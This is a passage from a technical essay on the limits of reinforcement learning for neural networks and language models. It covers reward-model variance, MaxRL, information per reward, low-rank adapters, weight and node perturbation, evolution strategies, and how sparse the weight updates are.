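This correlation could also arise because good responses are rare and PPO fails to find them. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every output. They first trained each network on several randomly chosen labels per example, then gave some examples a new correct label from outside that set. On those examples, the network started with almost all its probability on answers that were now equally wrong. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on them in a reasonable time, while supervised learning quickly reached the maximum. This is good evidence that the size of the gradient is itself an obstacle, separate from the difficulty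 of finding good responses.

The usual adjustments did not help on the language tasks. On NarrativeQA, higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for keeping the policy random did not raise PPO's training reward above 0.101, but a round of supervised learning beforehand raised the final figure to 0.537. With only 40% of the usual supervised steps, on 1% of the labelled prompts, PPO still reached 96% of the reward that followed a full round. A few demonstrations can apparently make the policy's behaviour varied enough for it to learn from the rewards. However, the models were small and are now old, and the experiments did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

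The follow-up *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies those learned rewards. A reward model is a network that scores responses, usually after training on human preferences. Developers tend to judge it by how often it ranks two responses correctly. But a reward model can rank everything correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, so that the variance of the reward is low. The paper proves that policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients, then takes a long time to raise the reward. The proven minimum time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises it tenfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with more variance could produce faster progress than a more accurate one. The variance also depends on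 the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be nearly useless for another.

Supervised learning can itself leave a model in this position. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failures in AI training. Without any training, the model scored 0.311 on the hard problems. Learning from 1,200 demonstrations raised the score to 0.785, while in the same pilot, fifteen steps of GRPO from the original model raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very few, but 60 steps of GRPO after the demonstrations also added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every sample, which the researchers think probably left GRPO with few differences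 in reward to learn from, though they didn't isolate that cause.

### Recovering the logarithm from samples

If following p is the handicap, it may be possible to use repeated attempts to follow log p more closely. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method of this kind, MaxRL, for tasks where each response is simply right or wrong. It starts from a standard expansion of the logarithm:

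log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. One minus that probability is known as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Taking gradients gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard problems. At a pass rate of 0.9, at least one of two attempts succeeds 99% of the time, so the later terms add little. At a pass rate of 0.01, even ten attempts produce a success less than 10% of the time.

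If we stop after T terms, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

In the three-action example, this factor is 1 for one term, 5.9 for eight and 11.1 for 64, by which point it has almost reached 1/p.

The gradient of log p equals the average of ∇ log π over successful responses only, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the whole response, so the terms don't have to be estimated separately. MaxRL can therefore sample N responses, add up ∇ log π for the K that succeed, and divide by K. Plain REINFORCE divides the same sum by N. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one counts for 1/8 under REINFORCE and 1/2 under MaxRL. If only one is correct, it counts for 1/8 under REINFORCE and 1 under MaxRL. If none is correct, neither method makes an update.

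The paper proves that dividing by K gives, on average, exactly the gradient of the first N terms. So while extra attempts in REINFORCE only make the estimate of ∇p less noisy, in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

The practical version subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The practical version also skips groups with no successes, which reduces the number of terms by one. If two of eight responses are correct, the advantage is 3 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. The following table shows how much weight each objective gives to a problem, relative to plain REINFORCE. The GRPO column assumes large groups.

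| Pass rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MaxRL, like supervised learning, gives the most weight to the hardest problems, while GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy ones. But MaxRL's weight cannot exceed the number of terms. For a pass rate of 1/100,000, sixteen terms increase the average gradient by a factor of about 16, whereas a label would increase it by a factor of 100,000. Nearly all groups of sixteen attempts would contain no success.

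The most direct test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It compared ordinary supervised learning, which uses the correct label, with REINFORCE and MaxRL, which received only a reward for whether a sampled label was right. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting pass rate, even with many samples per photograph, while MaxRL came close to supervised learning once it had enough samples. Since REINFORCE and MaxRL received the same kind of reward, this supports the idea that a large part of REINFORCE's disadvantage comes from its objective.

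MaxRL also did well where no direct comparison with labels was possible. In a maze task with a small network, it did better with four attempts per maze than a REINFORCE variant did with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and the REINFORCE variant improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and finished higher. The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main test sets. When a perfect checker could pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to do equally well. These models are fairly small, and the method doesn't yet extend to graded rewards or to episodes sampled from an older policy.

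Closeness to supervised learning isn't a sufficient reason to choose an objective, because following log p as closely as possible may not always be best. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a family of objectives with the gradient p^(−g) ∇p, where g = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and g = 1 gives log p. The best value of g depends on what the developer wants to improve. If the aim is a higher average score, raising the success rate on one problem from 0.01 to 0.02 adds no more than raising it on another from 0.50 to 0.51, and the second may be easier. A large g also gives more influence to groups with one or two lucky successes, which makes the updates noisier.

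### Counting bits

Information theory offers another way to compare labels with rewards. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information when it happens. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and the identity of one out of eight equally likely options carries three. If a policy gives the right answer a probability of p, a label that reveals this answer carries −log₂ p bits. A reward of 0 or 1 reveals only whether the policy's own answer was right, so on average it carries at most

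H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Most bits from a reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The factor p appears here too, in the first term of H(p). When an attempt with a pass rate of 1/100,000 succeeds, the reward carries 16.6 bits, the same as the label. But that happens once in 100,000 attempts, and each failure carries almost no information because failure was expected.

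A reward can't carry more information than a label, because anyone who knows the single right answer can work out the reward for every possible action. The last row of the table seems to show that a reward carries more once the policy is usually right, but its two columns measure different things. The label column gives the surprise when the likelier answer is right, while the reward column averages over both outcomes. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the policy gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Learning whether either answer is right is enough to identify the right one, so a label and a reward carry the same information. If we treat the policy's probabilities as its degrees of belief and average over both outcomes for the label too, it also carries 0.47 bits.

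The difference is real at low pass rates, which may take up most of training. If every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a policy that starts at 1/100,000 has to improve tenfold four times to reach 0.1, and until then each reward carries less than half a bit. This helps explain why developers give language models so much supervised training before they use any reward. It also helps explain Minsky's advice to train on gradually harder problems, which keeps the pass rate away from zero and one. Self-play has a similar effect in games, because a network that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time.

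The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the basic prediction in a small experiment of 60 training runs, in which networks memorize a random number between 1 and N. In theory, the number of episodes needed should stay constant as N grows if the networks learn from labels, and grow in proportion to N if they learn from a right-or-wrong reward. The post reports results that match the theory. However, the task is close to the best possible case for the theory, because the network starts with no relevant knowledge and the label contains nothing irrelevant.

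The difference is larger when a policy produces thousands of tokens for each reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates the information per token in each kind of training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but each token provides less information as the model gets better at predicting text. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. For reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, he assumes episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Episodes for long tasks such as software projects could exceed a million tokens, which would give less than one bit per million tokens.

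Ord notes that these are upper limits. A model may not learn everything in a signal, and the exact wording of a hasty forum comment may not be worth learning. The episode lengths are also rough guesses, because the leading companies rarely publish them. Ord's account of how much information is available is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much any model absorbs.

The limit of one bit per episode also depends on the reward's design. A score with eleven levels could carry up to about 3.5 bits. If a checker marked each of 3,000 tokens right or wrong, the limit would be 3,000 bits. In distillation, where a stronger model supplies its probabilities for every token, the signal can carry even more information. Ord accepts that graded rewards raise the limit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a single score.

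Even modest partial credit can help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. One version of the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and two others gave partial credit. After equal amounts of training, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored worst in all three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact matches. Partial credit may have helped by creating more variation within each group of responses, but the paper doesn't establish this. Partial credit may also matter more for small models, which seldom get an answer exactly right.

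### How little the weights need to store

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of trainable weights should be enough to hold it. John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines tested this prediction in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a network's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each grid of weights, it trains two much thinner grids and adds their product to the original. At rank 1, the smallest setting, one of the thin grids is a single column and the other is a single row. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 addition has only 8,192 trainable numbers. At rank 1, Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million trainable parameters.

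One experiment trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each. Each response's reward could carry at most one bit, so the rewards could carry at most 320,000 bits in total. The number of bits is about a tenth of the number of trainable parameters, so Thinking Machines expected rank 1 to be sufficient.

When a range of learning rates was tried for each method, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise in the results. The same was true on a set of school mathematics problems. In a larger experiment with another 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, LoRA at different ranks and full training improved almost identically. In supervised learning, however, low-rank LoRA fell behind on large datasets once it seemed to run out of capacity.

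This result tests a surprising prediction, though indirectly. It shows that the change needed for these tasks fits into a small number of parameters, but it doesn't establish that this is because the rewards carried little information. A capable model might need only a slight adjustment to do better at mathematics, whatever signal it learned from.

The limit of 320,000 bits is also higher than necessary. The checker compares each final answer with an answer key, so it can reveal only the key's answer to each problem. Thirty-two responses contain at most 32 different answers, and their rewards show which of these is right, or that none is. That makes 33 possibilities, or about five bits per problem, which lowers the limit for 10,000 problems to about 50,000 bits. Each reward changes billions of weights, but this doesn't raise the limit, because the reward only scales a direction that the software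 can compute without it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds fixed patterns of change from each layer's existing weights and some random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers that set how much of each pattern to add, and many layers can share the same numbers.

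The researchers trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school mathematics problems. The model answered 91% of the test problems correctly with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised learning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters.

How much the model gained is unclear. The paper's text gives its original score as 76%, but a results table gives 88.2%, taken from an earlier study. Compared with the higher figure, training 13 parameters added only about three points, and supervised learning made the model worse. Results from training on harder problems are more convincing. The average score across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with every weight trained. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the earlier study, so differences in testing could account for some of the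 gap.

The experiment casts doubt on the idea that gains depend on how many bits a model receives. GRPO used four responses to each GSM8K problem and went through the problems three times, for a total of 90,000 rewards. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can store only 208 bits, so the weights can't have stored most of the information the rewards carried, and the gains don't seem to have required it.

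Those 208 bits were useful only because the model already knew a great deal. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen models responded much more to very small updates, and may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they don't show that a few bytes could teach a model an unfamiliar skill.

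### Few bits about the right thing

Some bits are more useful than others, and a count of bits ignores the difference. In a demonstration of 3,000 tokens, most of the labels concern phrasing, layout and the order of routine steps. Supervised learning trains the network to reproduce all of this, although only some of it affects whether the answer is right. A reward carries at most one bit per response, but that bit concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

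Morris and colleagues propose that this is why reinforcement learning did so much better with very few parameters. Features of a response that help produce right answers tend to occur with higher rewards, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel. A demonstration has no score attached, so supervised learning can't separate the useful features from the irrelevant ones and has to store both. The results fit this hypothesis, but the experiments didn't test the mechanism. In the supervised runs, the model was also learning from text it hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues note that training on a model's own outputs might give different results.

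However, training a model on its own outputs does not give it a label's worth of information for each token. If the software collects the model's correct responses and uses them as demonstrations, every token has a label, but the labels came from the model, so the only new information is which responses passed the check. The MaxRL result shows that the average gradient over these responses is the gradient of log p. This kind of supervised learning is therefore a policy gradient method, with the same limit on what it can learn from the checker.

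Reinforcement learning can improve a strong language model within a few hundred steps, while a network that learns a video game from scratch may need millions of attempts. A more speculative version of the argument could explain this difference. After pretraining, the language model may need only a small change to perform well, so a few bits of relevant information may be enough. The game-playing network has to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen. This explanation fits the experiments with small adapters, but nobody has measured how many bits a given improvement needs, which makes it hard to predict where reinforcement learning will work.

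It is also consistent with the concern in Ord's essay. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has produced impressive results, and his best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. Pretraining covers every subject that people write about, so models often gained abilities that their developers hadn't planned. Rewards apply only to the tasks that developers choose, so he expects fewer unplanned gains as companies rely more on rewards. The adapter experiments can't settle this, because their models were trained and tested on mathematics.

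## Which weights get the credit

With an adapter, developers choose in advance which weights training can change. When they train the whole network, backpropagation gives every weight a share of the credit. Each weight's share depends on how strongly it affects the log-probability of the action taken, not on the reward, so the shares don't measure how much each weight contributed to earning the reward.

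### A unit that was active by coincidence

In a simplified table tennis game, the ball comes high or low equally often, the network moves its paddle up or down, and returning the ball earns a reward of 1. Two hidden units feed the logits. The ball unit has an activity of 1 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low. The score unit has an activity of 1 when the score on the screen is odd, but the score doesn't affect where the ball goes. All the weights from these units to the logits start at zero, so the network moves the paddle up half the time whatever the input.

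Suppose the ball comes high while the score is odd, the network happens to move up, and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, the weight from the ball unit to the "up" logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.05. The weight from the score unit rises by the same amount. Both weights were zero, so neither unit had influenced the move, but both get credit because a larger weight from either would have made the move more likely.

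The network is now slightly more likely to move up whenever the score is odd, and the mistake can spread to earlier layers. The first success didn't change the weights that feed the score unit, because the unit's activity had no effect on the logits. Now it does, so the next time the network moves up and succeeds with an odd score, the update will also strengthen the weights that activate the score unit.

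Over many attempts, the two units' weights diverge. When the score is odd and the ball is low, a successful move is downward, which lowers the weight from the score unit to the "up" logit by 0.05. High and low balls are equally common, so the increases and decreases to this weight cancel on average. If the software adds up the updates from 100 attempts before applying them, the ball unit's weight rises by about 1.25, while the score unit's weight typically ends up about 0.25 above or below zero. After 10,000 attempts, the ball unit's weight would have changed about 50 times as much as the score unit's, compared with 5 times after 100. But a real network has thousands of units that respond to irrelevant features, and the errors in their weights can add up.

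The same kind of mistake occurs in supervised learning. If each attempt came with a label for the right move, the score unit's weight would still rise with every high ball and fall with every low one. The ratio after 100 attempts would be about 7 to 1, because every attempt would produce an update, not just the successful half. Labels help here by providing more updates, but backpropagation still divides each update among the weights by the same rule as in reinforcement learning.

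A unit can also be responsible for a success and get almost no credit. Suppose that after long training the ball unit makes the network move up with probability 0.999 when the ball is high. The network now succeeds because of this unit, but the logit error is only 0.001, so another success raises the weight by only 0.0001. The update is small because there is little left to learn. A weight's entry in the gradient measures how much changing the weight would make the action more likely. To measure the unit's contribution to the reward, we could switch it off and see how far the success rate fell, but that would take a separate set of attempts for every unit.

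### Learning without a backward pass

The value of backpropagation is easier to see from what happens without it. Weight perturbation treats the network as a sealed box. It first runs the network on an input and records the error E. It then adds a small random number to every weight at once, runs the network again and records the new error E′. Finally, it changes each weight in proportion to that weight's own random number, multiplied by the fall in error:

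Δw = −(η / σ²) (E′ − E) ψ

Here ψ is the random number added to this weight, σ is the typical size of these numbers, and η is the learning rate. The change in error is a single number that applies to every weight.

Suppose a network has two weights. Raising the first lowers the error at a rate of 1, and changing the second has no effect. On one trial, the method randomly raises the first weight by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. The error falls by 0.01, so the update is η × (1, −1). The useless weight changes as much as the useful one because the method uses only the total change in error, which doesn't show which weight caused it. On another trial, both weights might go up by 0.01, for an update of η × (1, 1). The average of the two updates is η × (1, 0), which backpropagation would have computed directly. If only one of a thousand weights affected the error, every trial would make 999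 random changes along with the useful one.

Node perturbation uses a little knowledge of the network's structure. It adds a random number ξ to the total input of each unit and leaves the weights alone. If the error falls, the unit should receive more of that input, or less if ξ was negative. The method then multiplies by the activity x on each connection to find how much each weight should change:

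Δw_ij = −(η / σ²) (E′ − E) ξ_i x_j

A unit with 100 incoming weights needs one random number instead of 100. Its weights from silent inputs don't change, because x is zero for those inputs.

REINFORCE has the same form, with the logit error in place of the random number. A modern policy network in effect uses node perturbation at its output and backpropagation everywhere else, so the amount of randomness doesn't grow with the number of weights.

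In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how much the extra randomness slows learning. Their network has N inputs, M outputs and a single layer of weights, and learns from random inputs to copy another network of the same shape. The table gives the number of examples each method needs, at its best learning rate, to cut the error to about 37% of its starting value. The last column uses 20 inputs and 25 outputs, as in one of their simulations.

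| Method | Random numbers per trial | Examples needed | With N = 20 and M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | N | 20 |
| Node perturbation | M | MN | 500 |
| Weight perturbation | MN | MN² | 10,000 |

Node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of the number of outputs, and weight perturbation is slower by a further factor of the number of inputs. Werfel and colleagues explain that the noise in a weight-perturbation update is typically √(MN) times larger than the useful part, so averaging it away takes about MN samples. Varying one weight at a time, as in Minsky's hill-climbing, scales no better, because although each weight could take a larger step, the method would have to go through all MN weights in turn. Both perturbation methods also leave some final error, because their random changes keep disturbing the network even when its weights are already right.

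However, all three methods produce identical learning curves if they use the same, very small learning rate. When steps are small, only the part of an update that lies along the gradient noticeably affects the error. Badly assigned credit therefore slows learning by limiting how large a step is safe, but the network still improves on average.

### How many directions matter

Werfel and colleagues describe their calculation as a worst case of sorts, because the inputs vary equally in every direction, and only one setting of the weights is correct in their task. In *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (2022), Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer studied tasks where the inputs vary in only a few independent ways, so many settings of the weights work equally well. When a network with M outputs is trained repeatedly on one fixed sequence whose inputs have an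 effective dimension N_eff, weight and node perturbation are both slower than gradient descent by a factor of about M × N_eff. With 100 inputs, 10 outputs and an effective dimension of 10, the network has 1,000 weights, but the factor is about 100.

Weight perturbation has an advantage on long tasks. It uses one set of random numbers for the whole attempt, while node perturbation needs new ones at every time step because a unit may need more input at one moment and less at another. In this analysis, both methods learned the fixed sequence at the same speed, but node perturbation's final error was larger by a factor equal to the number of time steps divided by N_eff.

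Weight perturbation still assigns credit poorly. Weights that don't matter for the current attempt change at random, and these changes can hurt performance when a later attempt depends on those weights. Züge and colleagues found that grouping many examples into each attempt helps, because more of the weights then affect the score. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network of nearly 80,000 weights. Weight perturbation reached about 69% accuracy when each score covered one image and 92% when it covered 1,000.

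Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, gives the earlier study's exact accuracies as 92.3% for weight perturbation and 97.7% for gradient descent, after 50,000 updates each. To find out whether the gap is permanent, he trained with batches of 4,000 to 10,000 images for about 450,000 updates. Weight perturbation reached about 97%, within a percentage point of the best results from backpropagation. At the larger batch size, this took about 75,000 passes through the training images. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2%, compared with 97.4% for backpropagation. A network with five hidden layers reached only 73.1% in ten passes, and its accuracy collapsed in one of the longer runs. These results fit Werfel and colleagues' finding that random credit mainly slows learning. But they come from Inoue's 2023 master's thesis, and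 he has not released the training logs.

### Thirty random copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied weight perturbation to language models with billions of weights, although the worst-case calculation implies that it should be useless at that size. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that test a population of randomly changed copies and combine the changes according to how well the copies did. In their version, each round creates 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to every weight of each copy. The copies always choose the most probable token when answering the problems, so any difference in their scores comes from the changed weights. The software subtracts the average score from each copy's score and divides by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does. It then multiplies each copy's noise by that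 copy's result, adds up the 30 products, and moves the model a small step in the resulting direction.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to reach 950, since 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, for four of the seven models. The GRPO column gives the better result from group sizes of 8 and 30.

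| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, using the same settings for each. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but tried only a few combinations of two settings, so more tuning might narrow the gap. Countdown is a narrow task, so the method might not work as well on more varied problems.

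Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning needs accurate credit for each weight. If the reward changed linearly with the weights, an update built from 30 random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions would be almost perpendicular to the gradient, with only about 1/15,000 of its length in the gradient's direction. Training can succeed with such updates only if the rest of the movement does little harm, which suggests that the model's behaviour on the task depends on few of the possible directions. Earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights, so pretraining may be what makes a population of 30 sufficient. The method also holds its noise fixed for a whole response, so it doesn't need to assign credit to individual tokens.

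### How many weights change

PPO and GRPO do use backpropagation, so we can ask whether their changes are concentrated in the weights that matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training, across seven training methods and ten models. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, which they summarize as updating only 5% to 30% of a model. After supervised learning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

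The changed weights were spread almost evenly through the layers, apart from the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. The changes were also nearly full-rank, at more than 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. The rank of a grid of changes is the smallest number of LoRA-style patterns, each one column times one row, that add up to it exactly. A high rank doesn't show that all those patterns contribute to performance, because rank ignores the size of the changes. Tiny random changes scattered over a fifth of a grid's entries would also make it nearly full-rank. Training can therefore produce nearly full-rank changes even though a rank-1 adapter can do equally well.

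Mukherjee and colleagues investigated why these weights stayed unchanged. Removing the limit on gradient size and the penalty for moving away from the reference model made little difference. The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised learning on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another. By contrast, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, left only about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that text the model already gives a high probability requires little change to the weights.

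### Changes too small to see

Number precision explains part of the pattern. Language models usually run on weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examined individual steps of GRPO training in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same value after rounding.

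The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a weight rarely moves much further than the learning rate in one step, however large its gradient. A typical learning rate for this kind of training is 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, where small movements can accumulate until they change the less precise one. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before that happens, which takes at least 26 steps in the same direction. In one set of experiments, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so developers can't simply take larger steps.

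Adam also removes much of the difference in size between the gradients of different weights. A weight with a large but erratic gradient may move less than one with a small, steady gradient. Because of rounding, an update that changes a small weight can also leave a large one unchanged. The list of weights that changed during training is therefore a poor record of which ones most influenced the actions.

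Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a test suited to bfloat16, because a fixed threshold is too strict for some weights and too loose for others. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised learning. The share depends heavily on the test. For the model DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, their test gave 54%, while the fixed threshold used by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Sparsity Curse* gave 77%. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and they cite a separate finding that it also mostly disappears when the weights are stored in a 32-bit format.

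However, they argue that precision amplifies the pattern but doesn't cause it, because the optimizer accumulates its changes in 32 bits. They also point out that five models trained from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one part of the network, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

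Reinforcement learning also changed what Zhu and colleagues call principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Any grid of weights is a sum of simple patterns that can be ranked by strength. The principal weights are the entries that are largest when only the strongest patterns are added together. Reinforcement learning left these strongest patterns almost unchanged, whereas supervised learning rotated them noticeably. When the researchers trained only the principal half of the weights, the policy moved away from its starting point more slowly than in ordinary training and did worse. Training mainly the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, gave results close to ordinary training.

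Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each step can change the policy only slightly, which they say favours directions that affect the network's behaviour less. To test the role of the pretrained weights, they rearranged some layers without changing the network's output. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights determine where the changes appear, but weaker evidence for their explanation, because the rearrangement also changed which positions held large and small weights. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would hide many of their changes.

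### Small updates or precise credit

Changing only a few weights would be a sign of precise credit if no other weights could have produced the improvement. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to supporting this when they repeated the training of two models and allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The results were almost identical to the originals, and in one case accuracy on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 69.8% to 72.2%. This shows that those weights are enough to reproduce the improvement, but not that other weights couldn't have done the same.

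In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained with GRPO. They did this for 20 selections, any two of which had almost no weights in common. Nearly all the selections matched or beat training the full model on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. Performance remained fairly good down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at around 0.01%.

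The models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training collapsed more often than usual. The 1% runs also used a learning rate 100 times higher, presumably because each weight has to move further when fewer weights share the change. Within those limits, the choice of weights hardly matters as long as there are enough of them. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the policy responds to only a small number of directions in weight space, about 44 for the smaller model on the sorting task. If so, a few thousand random weights can together move the model in any of those directions. Their proof assumes that no single weight dominates any of the directions, which they didn't establish for real models.

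The evidence therefore suggests that small updates explain the pattern of visible changes better than precise credit does. Nearly every weight receives some credit at every step, and which changes are visible depends heavily on the learning rate, the number format and how closely the training text resembles the model's own. The overlap between runs on different tasks also suggests that which weights change depends more on the pretrained model than on the skill that earned the reward. Backpropagation is still better than random credit, because it computes in one pass a direction that perturbation methods have to estimate from many trials. But a strong pretrained model can improve even when much of the credit goes to weights that didn't need to change.

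Developers sometimes merge two models trained from the same starting point by averaging their weights, or by adding both sets of changes to the original. Models trained with reinforcement learning can merge poorly, even if the training changes so few weights that the two sets of changes should rarely interfere. Wu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that did worse than the average of the two, while the same methods improved a pair trained with supervised learning.

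The changes in the two reinforcement learning models were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, although both models had learned mathematics. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues think that the randomness of reinforcement learning leads each run to a different solution. Alternatively, much of each change may be accumulated noise that has little effect on the model's own behaviour. Independent noise in so many dimensions is almost always close to perpendicular. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to chance. Comparing two runs that differed only in their random draws would be a better test.

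## Which actions get the credit

Backpropagation divides the credit for an action among the weights, but the software first has to calculate how much credit the action gets. The simplest methods give every action in an episode the same amount. This is right on average over many episodes, but in a single episode nearly all the credit may go to actions that made no difference.

### One choice in a thousand

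Suppose an episode consists of 1,000 independent choices between options A and B. Each choice has its own logit, and the policy picks each option half the time. Only one choice affects the reward, which is 1 if the policy picks A there and 0 if it picks B. The baseline is the average reward, 0.5, so all 1,000 actions in an episode have an advantage of +0.5 if the reward is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0.

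For an even choice with one logit, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 if the policy picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. At the deciding choice, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 if the policy picks A and −0.5 × −0.5 if it picks B, so every episode moves that logit by 0.25 in the right direction, before the learning rate is applied. Each of the other logits also moves by 0.25, but in a random direction, because the option picked there has nothing to do with the reward.

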